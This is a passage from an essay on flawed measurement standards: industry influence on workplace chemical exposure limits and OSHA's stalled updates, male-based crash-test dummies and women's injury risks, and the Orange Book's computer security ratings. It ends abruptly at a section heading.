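The committee had little data to work with. Until 1971 no federal agency regulated chemical hazards in general industry, and companies held most of the data on exposure and illness and had no duty to share it. In 1969 the committee's chairman, the government toxicologist Herbert Stokinger, called the chemical industry's contribution of data on new substances "pathetic". The members were unpaid, and even in the late 1980s the committee's budget was only $30,000 a year, most of which went on travel and lodging.

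Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, investigated how much the committee had relied on what companies told it privately. They read the ACGIH's 1986 justifications for its limits, which covered just under 600 chemicals, and noted each reference to an unpublished company communication. From the full text, they judged that such communications were important for 89 substances and the only basis for another 15, a total of 104, or more than one in six. They expected other experts to arrive at slightly different lists.

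They also searched government files and asked the ACGIH and the companies for the communications, but found written copies of far fewer than half. Some had never been written down because the company had telephoned. For ethylenimine, which causes cancer in animals, the committee recorded that "industrial experience has been good". The only basis for this statement was a Dow Chemical doctor's account of a phone call with his counterpart at the only other major manufacturer.

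The limit for lead, for example, was 0.15 milligrams per cubic metre of air from 1946 to 1956. The committee raised it to 0.20 in 1957, and later explained that many industries had found 0.15 difficult to achieve and that long industrial experience had not indicated harm. It gave no reference for this experience. When an international commission recommended 0.15 in 1968, the committee reviewed the basis for its own figure and listed three unpublished items, from the Lead Industries Association, the oil company Texaco and the smelting company Asarco. Nearly twenty years later Stokinger could not recall what they had contained, and Castleman and Ziem found no copies.

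At a meeting in May 1970, a General Motors hygienist acknowledged that the company's own guideline for lead was 0.15 milligrams per cubic meter of air. The committee then returned to that figure. In 1978 OSHA set its lead limit at 0.05, a quarter of the limit on the 1968 list.

The most blatant conflicts of interest came too late to affect the limits that became law in 1971. Dow's first representative joined the committee in 1970 and DuPont's in 1972, and employees of both companies later drafted the justifications for limits on their own companies' products. In a follow-up, *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, Castleman and Ziem (1994) counted more than 40 Dow products that the committee had assigned to a single Dow toxicologist. In *Implications of OSHA's Reliance on TLVs in Developing the Air Contaminants Standard*, Robinson, Paxman and Rappaport (1991) overstate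 the earlier finding when they write that all 104 limits rested only on unpublished allegations, which was true of 15 of them.

But industry did influence some of the early numbers. In 1966 the committee proposed cutting the limit for vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, from 500 ppm to 50. At a meeting with 50 company representatives in Pittsburgh, Stokinger heard that 50 ppm might be too low, and the committee put off the change. The first legal limit was therefore 500 ppm. The deaths of vinyl chloride workers from angiosarcoma, a liver cancer, became known in 1974, and OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm. According to Castleman and Ziem, the industry met the new limit and quickly started growing again.

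### Illness or existing practice

Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, compared the limits with the studies the committee had cited for them. They tracked down about 80% of the published studies of human experience cited in the 1976 edition of the justifications, and kept those that clearly reported how much of a chemical people had breathed and how many of them it had affected. These studies covered 70 substances and 158 groups of people, typically with only 10 or 11 people in each group.

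Among people exposed at or below the limit, 17% had suffered adverse effects. The figure in the 1986 edition was 14%. The limit for chlorine dioxide, for example, was set at 0.1 ppm to prevent irritation and possible bronchitis. In the study the committee cited, 7 of 12 factory workers had slight bronchitis at concentrations below this limit.

Roach and Rappaport then examined what the limits did correlate with. They used r², the share (from 0 to 1) of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another explains.

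| Edition | Exposure relative to the limit, against the share of people affected | The limit, against the exposures in the cited studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 0.005 | 0.26 |
| 1986 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

In the 1976 data, people exposed well above the limits did not fare much worse than people exposed below them, which suggests that the limits did not mark the point where harm begins. The limits were closer to the exposures that researchers had found, generally within a factor of two of the average. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee had set limits at levels it thought industry could already achieve.

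The right-hand column is weaker evidence than it looks. Factories tend to keep more poisonous chemicals at lower concentrations, so limits based purely on health would also correlate with exposures. For 1986, the two researchers also used only studies of people at or below the limit, which creates some of the correlation. The number of people affected is harder to dismiss. Mild irritation does not account for it, because 15% of people were affected even where the limit was meant to prevent damage to health.

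The committee's leaders had already defended its work. Mastromatteo, its chairman in 1988, wrote that the limits were health-based recommendations drawn from published studies of people and animals, though they might not protect some unusually susceptible workers. Stokinger, a former chairman, wrote that year that in more than 40 years there had been "no instance of serious health effects" where employers kept to the limits. Carter, another former chairman, argued that the committee had to seek information from every source, including industry.

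Carter had a point, given who held the data, but Stokinger's claim is much harder to accept. Dow's own researchers had found four deaths from one type of leukaemia among its benzene workers, where they would have expected 0.9. An OSHA scientist put these workers' average exposure at 5.5 ppm, and the ACGIH limit had never been below 10 ppm.

Part of the dispute is over how to describe the limits. In 1948 the committee acknowledged that it balanced health against cost to industry, and Stokinger later praised "realistic" limits that spared companies from over-engineering their plants. Such a compromise may be defensible, but it is misleading to call it a level at which nearly all workers are safe. According to Castleman and Ziem, companies use that description in lawsuits as a "TLV defense", arguing that they were not to blame because exposures were thought to be below the limit and the limit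 was thought to be safe. Castleman and Ziem trace the idea to 1935, when a group of industrialists wanted approved dust standards that would "act as a defense against personal injury suits".

### From private list to federal law

Congress created OSHA through the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. New safety rules normally require public notice, a comment period and a hearing if anyone asks for one. To protect workers sooner, section 6(a) of the Act let OSHA skip these steps for two years when adopting existing federal standards and national consensus standards.

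The Department of Labor already applied the ACGIH's 1968 list to government contractors, so the list counted as a federal standard. OSHA took about 400 limits from it and about 25 from the American Standards Association, and all of them have been in effect since 29 May 1971. As with incorporation by reference, the law stayed with the 1968 edition while the ACGIH kept revising its list every year. The ACGIH says its values are not intended as legal standards.

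Congress expected the limits to be temporary. A Senate report on the Act called it essential that the standards be "constantly improved and replaced as new knowledge and techniques are developed".

### The price of changing a number

The limit for benzene, a solvent and a component of petrol, was hard to tighten. The legal limit of 10 ppm came from a 1969 consensus standard and was stricter than the ACGIH's 25 ppm. In 1977 OSHA proposed 1 ppm, because benzene causes leukaemia and there was no evidence of a safe level. It issued the rule in 1978, and the oil industry challenged it.

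In 1980 the Supreme Court struck the rule down, holding that OSHA had to show that workers faced a significant risk at the existing limit before lowering it. The Court gave a one-in-a-thousand chance of death as an example of a risk that a reasonable person might consider significant, though it did not require an exact probability. OSHA carried out a quantitative risk assessment, proposed 1 ppm again in 1985 and issued the final rule in September 1987. The change had taken ten years. One researcher had concluded in 1942 that benzene almost certainly caused leukaemia.

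Robinson and colleagues report that by the late 1980s OSHA had completed only 13 rules, covering 26 substances. The ACGIH's 1987 list set stricter limits than the law for 234 substances and included 168 that OSHA did not regulate.

In January 1989, OSHA tried to catch up with a single rule on 428 substances, which lowered 212 limits and added 164 new ones. About 90% of the final limits matched the ACGIH's. OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which Congress had set up to advise OSHA, thought that 98 of the limits were still too weak. For 50 of these substances, NIOSH had recommended numerical limits, all stricter than OSHA's, typically by a factor of 2.5.

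Industry groups sued, arguing that OSHA had rushed through too many substances on too little evidence, and unions sued, arguing that the limits were too weak. The lawsuits challenged only 23 of the limits, but in July 1992 a federal appeals court threw out the whole rule. In its opinion, published on Justia as *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA*, the court accepted that OSHA may regulate many substances at once, so long as the evidence for each limit is sufficient on its own.

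The court found that, for most of the substances, OSHA had not estimated the risk at existing exposures or explained why the studies supported the limit it chose. The limit for bismuth telluride appeared to be based on one study, in which animals showed almost no effects at several times that concentration. The court also found that OSHA had not shown that each industry could comply. The agency had judged whether dry cleaners could afford a lower limit on their main solvent by comparing the cost with the sales and profits of all personal services, including barbers and funeral homes.

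The judges accepted that a mass update might be the only practical way for OSHA to revise the limits, but said Congress would have to change the law first.

Requiring this evidence is reasonable because a limit can impose large costs on thousands of businesses. But OSHA had not needed any of it in 1971, so the court's decision brought back hundreds of old limits that had never met the standard the new ones failed. OSHA stopped enforcing the new limits in March 1993 and wrote that many of the old ones were out of date and did not protect workers well enough.

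A smaller attempt followed in 1995. OSHA and NIOSH picked 60 priority substances, cut the list to 20 and then to 7, and studied those for several years, but no rule resulted. For some of the substances, the remaining analysis would have taken too much of OSHA's resources. For others, including carbon disulfide, exposures had fallen substantially without a new rule. Workers may therefore breathe less of a substance than an old limit allows, and the harm may be smaller than the gap between old and new limits suggests.

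### The limits in 2026

OSHA now says on its website that many of its exposure limits are "outdated and inadequate for ensuring protection of worker health". It adopted about 425 limits in 1971. Since then it has issued standards with new limits for 16 agents and standards without limits for 13 carcinogens, so roughly 400 of the original limits must still apply. The agency lists its limits alongside those from California, NIOSH and the ACGIH, which are usually stricter, and recommends that employers consider using these alternatives, though only OSHA's own limits are binding under federal law.

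States that run their own safety programmes can go further. In November 2026 a California board proposed a much lower limit for trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent. The board estimates that this would cut workers' lifetime cancer risk from 106 cases per 1,000 to one, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *California Proposes Much Lower Worker Exposure Limit for Cancer-Causing TCE* (2026). Washington State is reviewing when employers must move workers away from lead and when those workers may return, but it would not change the limits on lead in air, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Washington L&I Weighs Updates to Lead Rules on Medical Removal* (2026).

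### Influence and procedure

Company influence helps to explain why some of the first limits were weak, but not why so many are still in force. Critics accused the ACGIH of serving industry, and its committee included employees of Dow and DuPont, yet by 1987 it had lowered hundreds of its own limits. It was revising them much faster than the government could. Industry as a whole did not insist on the old limits either. The Chemical Manufacturers Association supported the 1989 rule, and the US Chamber of Commerce backed an update in 2011.

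The legal procedure is the better explanation for the years after 1971, but it can't explain what happened earlier. Egilman and Reinert argue in *The Origin and Development of the Asbestos Threshold Limit Value* that the ACGIH's asbestos guideline was known to be inadequate when it was first proposed, and that it drew severe criticism from 1946 to 1968. The committee reissued its list every year and could change it without a court's permission, but the guideline stayed the same until 1971.

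The two problems need different remedies. A committee free of company influence might have produced a better list in 1968, but section 6(a) would have frozen that list too. With an easier procedure, OSHA could have kept the 1989 limits, but those included 98 that NIOSH thought too weak.

At a meeting OSHA held in 1996, almost everyone from industry and labour agreed that the exposure limits needed updating, but no group fully supported the agency's plan for updating them.

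## Car crashes: the dummy built as an average man

Car buyers want to know how badly a collision would hurt them. A hygienist can sample the air that workers breathe, but crash testers can't crash a car with a living person in it. They estimate injuries with a dummy, a jointed figure of metal, rubber and plastic with sensors inside. The main dummy in US tests has been modeled on an average-sized man since the 1970s. Cars have become much safer since then, but the tests had gaps that took decades to find, and some remain.

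### From a sensor reading to a risk of injury

A dummy's sensors record how sharply its head accelerates, the forces on its neck and thighs, and how far its chest compresses. *Vehicle Safety* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains how researchers infer the risk of injury from these readings. They run crash tests on cadavers, record the injuries and compare them with the forces on a dummy. They then draw an injury risk curve, which gives the probability of injury for each reading.

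The best-known formula is the head injury criterion (HIC), which uses the acceleration of the dummy's head in multiples of gravity (g). For any stretch of the crash from time t₁ to time t₂, in seconds, the formula is:

HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

A computer calculates a result for every stretch of up to 15 milliseconds and keeps the highest. Under the US safety standard, a car fails if that result exceeds 700.

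Suppose a head loses 21 km/h of speed against an airbag, at a steady 40 g for 15 milliseconds. The HIC is 0.015 × 40^2.5, or about 152. If the head hits a hard surface instead and loses the same speed in a third of the time, at 120 g for 5 milliseconds, the HIC is about 789, roughly five times as high, and the car fails.

The exponent of 2.5 comes largely from old experiments on skull fracture, and the formula leaves out head rotation, which causes many brain injuries. On the risk curve used in the federal ratings, a HIC of 700 means about an 11% chance of serious head injury, and one of 350 means less than 2%.

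### Why the first dummy was a man

The US Air Force commissioned the first crash-test dummy in 1949 to test ejection seats. The dummy represented a large man because the pilots were men. When the government began to write crash rules for cars, its most urgent problem was making the tests reliable, because the law required safety standards to be objective. In 1972, in a case brought by Chrysler and other carmakers, a federal appeals court sent back a rule on automatic restraints because the government had specified the dummy too loosely for different laboratories to get the same result.

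The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, responded in 1973 by requiring the Hybrid II, a mid-sized male dummy that General Motors helped develop. *Hybrid II 50th Male*, a page from Humanetics, which now makes the dummy, calls it the first "repeatable and reproducible" dummy that any regulator required for vehicle testing.

A mid-sized man was an understandable choice for a single standard dummy, because most of the people who died in crashes were men. Decades later, NHTSA gave the same reason for developing an advanced male dummy before a female one. Most of the cadavers used to collect early injury data also resembled the mid-sized male dummy. The dummy and the data then reinforced each other, much as QWERTY typewriters and trained typists had. Each new test on a male body made the male dummy's readings easier to interpret, while a laboratory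 that wanted to use another dummy had less data for interpreting its readings.

The next model, the Hybrid III, entered the regulations in 1986. It was still there in July 2026, according to *§ 572.31 General description* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules. Manufacturers must certify that a new car meets the safety standards before they can sell it. NHTSA also runs the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which converts dummy readings into a rating of one to five stars that manufacturers must print on a new car's information label. Both certification and the ratings depend on dummies that the regulations specify down to the drawings of their parts.

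The Hybrid III dummy weighs about 78 kg. Americans have become heavier since its designers chose that weight, and GAO puts the average American woman at 161 pounds (73 kg). Judged by weight alone, this dummy built to represent an average man is now a reasonable match for an average woman.

### What stood in for women

For years the federal standard required cars to protect an unbelted, mid-sized male dummy in a frontal crash at 30 mph (48 km/h). An airbag powerful enough to do that could kill a small person sitting close to it. Frontal airbags killed more than 290 people between 1990 and 2008, many of them children, according to NHTSA. Most of the deaths were in vehicles built before 1998.

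A rule issued in 2000 therefore added a small female dummy to the frontal tests. It weighs about 49 kg and is smaller than about 95% of American women. It is essentially a scaled-down male dummy with minor changes, such as a different breastplate. It does not have a woman's wider hips, lower centre of gravity or smaller muscle mass, some of which affect how a seat belt fits. Its injury limits are largely scaled down too. The standard allows 63 mm of chest compression for the male dummy and 52 mm for the female one.

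The female dummy sits in the driver's seat in most of the tests for the federal standards, but in only one of the three types of test used for the star ratings. In the frontal rating test, it sits in the passenger seat. NHTSA officials told GAO that they had put the male dummy in the driver's seat to represent average adults of both sexes, and the small female dummy beside it to represent small adults and older children. This arrangement covered a wide range of sizes without the cost of additional crashes, but it relied on the assumption that an average woman would fare much like an average man.

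Svensson (2026), in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, examined this assumption for whiplash by simulating a 16 km/h rear impact with average-sized male and female dummies in seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4. In real crashes, these seats had protected men and women to different degrees. The two dummies moved so differently that results from one could not substitute for results from the other. Two seats are too few to show how common the problem is, but the experiment does show that a test with only a male dummy can miss it.

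### How much more often women are injured

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Forman, Poplin and colleagues (2019). *Automobile injury trends in the contemporary fleet* studied belted people in frontal crashes, using a national sample of crashes from 1998 to 2015 that included more than 31,000 people. It adjusted for the change in speed, the person's age, height and body mass index, and whether the vehicle was a 2009 or later model. Women had 73% greater odds of serious injury than men, according to the University of Virginia's news article *Study* (Samarrai, 2019). If 2 in 100 men were seriously injured in some group of crashes, 73% greater odds would mean that about 3.4 in 100 women were seriously injured.

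This analysis did not adjust for vehicle type, which matters because women and men tend to drive different vehicles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined this difference in *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* (2021). More than 20% of the men in its crash data were in pickups, compared with less than 5% of the women. Men also tended to be in heavier vehicles within each class. When one vehicle hit the side or rear of another, men were more likely to be driving the striking vehicle, whose driver is at lower risk.

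The full study, *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males* (Brumbelow and Jermakian, 2021), also found a large gap in frontal crashes at first. Women were about three times as likely as men to have a moderate injury, such as a broken bone, and twice as likely to have a serious one. Brumbelow and Jermakian then kept only crashes in which the front airbag had inflated and a mismatch between vehicles had not played a big part. In those crashes, women's odds of a moderate or worse injury were still 2.23 times men's, but the odds of a serious injury other than to the arms and legs were practically equal, with a ratio of 0.98.

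Vehicles and crash circumstances therefore explain much of the original gap. They may not explain all of the gap in serious injuries, since the 95% confidence interval around 0.98 ran from 0.56 to 1.7, and its upper end is nearly as large as the estimate from Forman and colleagues.

Two later studies also found a smaller gap. Craig, Atwood and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes*, used NHTSA data from 2000 to 2022 and allowed for 23 other factors, including vehicle type and weight. In frontal crashes, women's odds of a moderate or worse injury were 46% higher than men's. Their odds of a serious or worse injury were 16% higher, but this difference was not statistically significant. Across 150 combinations of injury and crash type, women had significantly higher odds in 39 and men in none. If sex made no difference, chance would produce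 about four such results for women. One weakness is that the researchers had to estimate at least one missing detail for 68% of the people in the data.

An IIHS study, *Comparison of male and female SUV-driver injury rates in similar crashes*, accounted for vehicle choice by looking only at belted SUV drivers in head-on crashes. Women were 17% more likely than men to suffer a serious or fatal injury. When the other vehicle was also an SUV, the difference was 11% and not statistically significant.

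The difference in deaths has narrowed as well. GAO takes its figures from *Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts* (Noh, Atwood and colleagues, 2022). In similar crashes, women in the front seats were 19.9% more likely to die than men in vehicles from model years 1960 to 1999, but only 2.9% more likely in those from 2015 to 2020. The second estimate has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points either way. However, *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* (Abrams and Bass, 2024) found that 25-year-old women in passenger cars were still about 12% more likely to die than men of the same age in the 2010–2020 data, and that the pattern held regardless of vehicle type, seat belt use or airbag deployment.

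Women's higher risk of moderate injury, especially to the legs and feet, is the finding that holds up best after these adjustments. In the IIHS's matched frontal crashes, women were more than two and a half times as likely as men to have a moderate leg injury. NHTSA estimates that women's risk of a moderate or worse foot or ankle injury in frontal crashes is 128% higher than men's.

The dummies in the federal tests have no sensors in their lower legs. In 2002 NHTSA acknowledged that women were at greater risk of leg injuries and saw "considerable merit" in adding such sensors, but it did not pursue the proposal. Adding them might not have been enough, because the IIHS has long measured forces on a male dummy's lower legs in its own frontal tests, and women still have more leg injuries than men in cars that do well in those tests. Shorter drivers sit closer to the pedals, which may be part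 of the reason, but several experts told GAO that the causes are not well understood.

### Safer cars from an incomplete test

Despite these gaps, crash testing has done a lot of good. Forman and colleagues found that people in vehicles from 2009 onwards had 55% lower odds of serious injury than people in older ones. NHTSA estimates that front airbags saved about 50,000 lives between 1987 and 2018, and that seat belts saved almost 375,000 between 1975 and 2017. Not all of this is due to testing, since belts save lives only when people wear them, but dummies helped engineers improve both devices.

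Brumbelow and Jermakian found that safer vehicle designs helped women as much as men, or more, for most kinds of injury. Even the scaled-down female dummy was useful. In 2009 NHTSA began requiring it in the driver's seat for a test in which the car slides sideways into a pole, partly to encourage side airbags that would protect shorter people. In vehicles with side airbags, women's extra risk of death is close to zero.

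Tests with a male dummy could help women because carmakers improved their scores mainly by strengthening the passenger compartment and fitting better belts and airbags, which protect most people. The smoking machine was misleading because cigarette makers could lower its tar reading by punching holes in the filter, which did almost nothing for smokers. An incomplete measure like the car test can do a lot of good if the easiest way to score well also serves the purpose of the test.

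Early airbags are the main exception. They protected the dummy in the test but killed some people smaller than it. They still saved far more people than they killed, and the remedy was to add another dummy rather than abandon the test.

### The crash that older tests missed

By the late 2000s, nearly every new car did well in the existing frontal tests. The IIHS then studied how people were still being hurt in cars with its top rating. In 2009, it reported that nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that seriously injured or killed someone in a front seat were small-overlap crashes, in which only the outer edge of the car's front hits something, such as a tree, a pole or the corner of another car.

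The older tests gave carmakers little reason to prepare for small-overlap crashes. In the federal frontal test, the car's full width hits a barrier, and in the main IIHS test, 40% of its width does. Both tests load the strong beams that run lengthwise behind the bumper and absorb energy as they crumple. In small-overlap crashes, the obstacle can pass outside these beams and push the front wheel back towards the driver's feet.

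In 2012 the IIHS introduced a test in which a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph (64 km/h). The IIHS first tested 11 luxury and near-luxury cars. Two earned the top rating of "good", one was "acceptable", four were "marginal" and four were "poor". The crash tore the driver's door off the Volkswagen CC.

Carmakers quickly strengthened the outer structure and extended the side curtain airbags, but some concentrated on the driver's side, the only side the IIHS tested. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good ratings for the driver, and only one would have earned a good rating. The IIHS began rating passenger-side protection the following year. Drivers had gained real protection, but Goodhart's law had applied within four years of the test's introduction.

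The IIHS could move this fast because it is a private body that needs no formal rule to add a test. NHTSA asked for comments in 2015 and again in 2022 on a new angled frontal crash for its ratings, but by early 2023 it had not adopted one. The small-overlap test changed the type of crash but kept the mid-sized male Hybrid III dummy in the driver's seat.

### A new dummy and the cost of changing

On 20 November 2025, the US government released the design of the THOR-05F, an advanced female dummy for frontal crashes. It has more than 150 sensors, including some in the lower legs, and its shape and movement are based on female bodies. Manufacturers may now build it and carmakers may test with it, but no rule requires them to. The government will consider the dummy for ratings and safety standards only after publishing a final rule, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s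 Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Design* (2025).

Development had already taken a decade. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that NHTSA and Humanetics built three prototypes between 2015 and 2018, and that NHTSA spent the next four years evaluating them. The prototypes did well in the front seat, but rear-seat tests at 56 km/h broke parts of the chest, so engineers redesigned the chest between 2022 and 2024. NHTSA then had to repeat the evaluation.

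NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) reports that researchers have analysed more than 570 tests from several dummies and laboratories and found no problems with the consistency of the results. They have not finished the injury criteria, which are needed to tell how dangerous a given reading is, so the evidence for the dummy's validity is still incomplete. To develop the criteria for the neck, chest, abdomen, pelvis and legs, they must subject female cadavers and the dummy to similar impacts and compare the results. These experiments are expensive, and there is much less earlier research on women than on men.

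Changing dummies also makes old and new results hard to compare. A new dummy has a different chest and different sensors, so the same crash may give a different reading even if the danger to a person is the same. Suppose a car earns five stars with the old dummy, and the next model of the car earns four with the new one. The newer car may be less safe, or the new dummy may have detected a danger that the older car also had. The EU would face a similar problem if it changed its cigarette test, because the existing limits are based on the old machine's readings.

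NHTSA plans to crash the same car models with the old and new dummies and compare the injury risks they indicate, partly to check that the new dummy's injury limits are reasonable. This will help connect the two sets of results. But if the dummies disagree, the old one may be wrong, in which case adjusting the new limits until the results match would bring back the errors the new dummy was meant to correct.

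Some improvements do not need a new dummy. NHTSA's *Roadmap for Mid-Term Potential Updates to NCAP Evaluations* included a plan to put the existing small female dummy in the driver's seat for the frontal rating test. But PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* reports that in 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying its updated crashworthiness ratings by two years, with comments due by 16 October.

The advanced male dummy has taken even longer. NHTSA has worked on it since the mid-1980s, and the European ratings programme began using a version in 2020. NHTSA proposed adding it to the US regulations in 2023 and was still considering the comments in 2026.

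The THOR-05F also represents a small woman, not an average one. NHTSA is supporting a computer model of an average-sized woman and collecting data that would help it decide whether to build a physical dummy of that size.

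## Computer security: the Orange Book and what it could certify

An organisation that keeps secrets on a computer wants to know whether an intruder could get at them. Trying to break in can show that the system is insecure, but a failed attack may just mean that the attacker wasn't good enough. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover, for rating the security of commercial computer systems. It reissued the criteria as a formal standard in 1985. Tobacco and chemical companies had helped to shape the measures applied to their products, but here a customer wrote the criteria. Even so, most of the market had little use for them.

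### Secrets on a shared machine

Early computers ran one job at a time, so the military could protect secrets by locking the machine that held them in a vault. In the 1960s, time-sharing systems began to let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) reports that the Air Force's airlift command wanted a computer that could hold details of its occasional classified missions and also serve staff who had no security clearance. An expert panel reported in 1970 that existing technology could not do this safely.

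Teams hired to break into military systems always seemed to succeed, even after programmers had spent heavily on fixing the holes earlier teams had found. Roger Schell, an Air Force officer who sponsored much of the early research, wanted evaluation to be more than "a mere game of wits with an attacker". His solution was a mathematical model of security (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*). An evaluator would check that a system followed the model instead of having to imagine every possible attack.

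David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the most influential model in the early 1970s at the MITRE Corporation, a government research contractor. Every file has a classification (unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret), and every user has a clearance on the same scale. A program runs at a level no higher than its user's clearance. Two rules then apply:

- **No reading up:** a program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's.
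- **No writing down:** a program may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's.

Files and programs can also carry categories for particular subjects. To read a file, a program must hold all of the file's categories. To write to it, the file must carry all of the program's. Suppose a program is running at the secret level with the category "nuclear":

| Label on the file | Can the program read it? | Can the program write to it? |
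|---|---|---|
| Confidential, no category | Yes | No |
| Secret, nuclear | Yes | Yes |
| Top secret, nuclear | No | Yes |
| Secret, submarines | No | No |

The ban on writing down is a defence against Trojan horses, programs that appear useful but secretly do harm. Suppose an enemy has tampered with an analyst's word processor. The program can open a secret report, because the analyst is allowed to, and might then copy the text into an unclassified file that anyone can read. The rule blocks the copy, so nobody has to inspect the word processor for hidden instructions.

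Bell and LaPadula also proved that if a system starts in a secure state and every change obeys the rules, it stays secure. An evaluator could therefore check each type of change separately, without following every possible sequence of changes. But "secure" here means only that the system meets the model's definition. In 1985 John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary "System Z" that responds to any request by setting every label to the lowest level. Everyone can then read everything, yet McLean claimed the theorem still held. Researchers disagree about whether this refutes the model.

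Real computers also needed exceptions. A program that manages a shared printer has to handle both top secret and unclassified documents, so it needs permission to break the rule against writing down. Programs can also leak information without writing to a file. If opening a shared file stops other programs from changing it, a top secret program can open and close the file in a pattern that an unclassified program can detect, sending one bit at a time.

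Closing all such covert channels would have made computers too slow, so the Department of Defense (1985) judged them by how fast they could leak data. It considered a rate above 100 bits per second high, because many terminals ran at about that speed, and a rate below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. At eight bits per character, a 2,000-character page would leak in under three minutes at 100 bits per second and in about four and a half hours at 1 bit per second. Like many of the chemical exposure limits, these figures were a compromise between safety and practicality.

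### From D to A1

The Orange Book has seven classes. Each class above D includes the requirements of the classes below it:

| Class | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| D | None: the class for systems that fail evaluation for a higher one |
| C1 | Users log in and can keep others out of their files |
| C2 | The system records what each user does and clears old data from storage before reusing it |
| B1 | The system labels data and enforces the rules on reading and writing |
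| B2 | The design follows a formal security model, and the developer searches for covert channels |
| B3 | The part that enforces security is tamperproof and small enough to analyse thoroughly |
| A1 | The features are those of B3, with formal methods used to show that the design fits the model |

In the C classes, the owner of a file decides who else may see it. From B1 upwards, the system enforces security labels that the owner cannot override.

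Higher classes also required more testing. For the C classes, the guidelines called for at least two testers, five attacks of their own design and 20 hours of hands-on work. For A1, they called for three testers, 25 attacks and 50 hours each. The department acknowledged that no test of anything as complex as a computer system could be exhaustive, so a later attack could still succeed.

The top class, A1, required mathematical proof only about a system's design. Drafts had included a class A2 that extended the proof to the program itself, but verifying code was too slow. On one early project, highly trained specialists verified about two to six lines a day. At that pace, one person would have needed between 7 and 20 years to verify the 10,000 lines at the core of SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating, and there were probably fewer than 200 people with the training to do such work.

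Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built one of the leading theorem-proving programs, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof", because verifying a design gives little assurance about a program that may not follow it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, replied that proofs about code were irrelevant if the design was wrong, and that the vendor would have released several newer versions before anyone finished them. Neumann was probably right that effort spent on the design would do the most good. But a buyer who saw the class's official name, "Verified Design", could easily have thought that somebody had verified the product.

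### Secrecy and honest books

The department said that the criteria particularly emphasised preventing the disclosure of data. This suited mathematical modelling, since the military already had a strict system for classifying paper documents and a computer can easily compare two classification levels. Confidentiality was also what the customer cared about most. Researchers at MITRE had modelled integrity, the protection of data against unauthorised changes, in the early 1970s as well, but it never became as prominent.

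In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that businesses had different priorities. A company may worry less about who sees its accounts than about an employee altering them to hide a theft. Clark and Wilson proposed two safeguards from ordinary bookkeeping. Staff should change important data only through approved programs that keep the records consistent, for example by entering every payment as both a debit and a credit. No one person should control a whole transaction, so the person who orders goods should not also approve the payment.

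The Orange Book did not test for either safeguard. Its label rules could allow the kind of damage Clark and Wilson feared, because they stopped users from writing to files with a lower label but not to files with a higher one. An uncleared user who could not read a secret file could therefore still change it, unless the file's owner had separately refused permission.

The government evaluators took the criticism seriously. That October, their centre co-sponsored a workshop in response to the paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Commercial secrecy could also differ from military secrecy. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, Brewer and Nash modelled the rule that an adviser who has seen one company's confidential data may not see a competitor's. No ranking of clearances can express this rule, because what the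 adviser may read depends on what they have already read. Brewer and Nash called such commercial policies "quite alien" to the military thinking built into security products.

### Evaluations that outlasted the product

The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), did the evaluations. Vendors had helped review the drafts and thought they knew what to expect. IBM's security product RACF, which an early draft had named as a candidate for C2, received only C1 in 1984. People at the time attributed this mainly to its failure to clear old data from storage. IBM's engineers thought that clearing the data would slow the system too much.

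Other disputes were about the meaning of the text. The Orange Book was written by people who had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary, but different people applied its criteria. Evaluators and vendors argued, for example, over whether a message passing between two programs counted as a "named object" that needed access controls. The online forum where they debated such questions collected more than 2,500 entries. By the mid-1980s, evaluators also wanted detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the written requirements were minimal. Vendors hired people to produce these documents, which Lipner says served to satisfy the evaluators and not to guide the programmers.

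The higher classes took much longer. Work on Blacker, a set of devices for protecting a military network, began in 1984, and the devices received their A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Digital Equipment Corporation conceived a secure system for its VAX computers in 1981 and began full outside trials in late 1989. By then the hardware was slow and expensive compared with newer models, and many customers had moved from shared computers to individual workstations. Digital cancelled the project in 1990 without selling a copy. Lipner was the manager who cancelled it, and he had also reviewed the Orange Book before publication, so his history is partly a first-hand account.

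### The Windows NT rating

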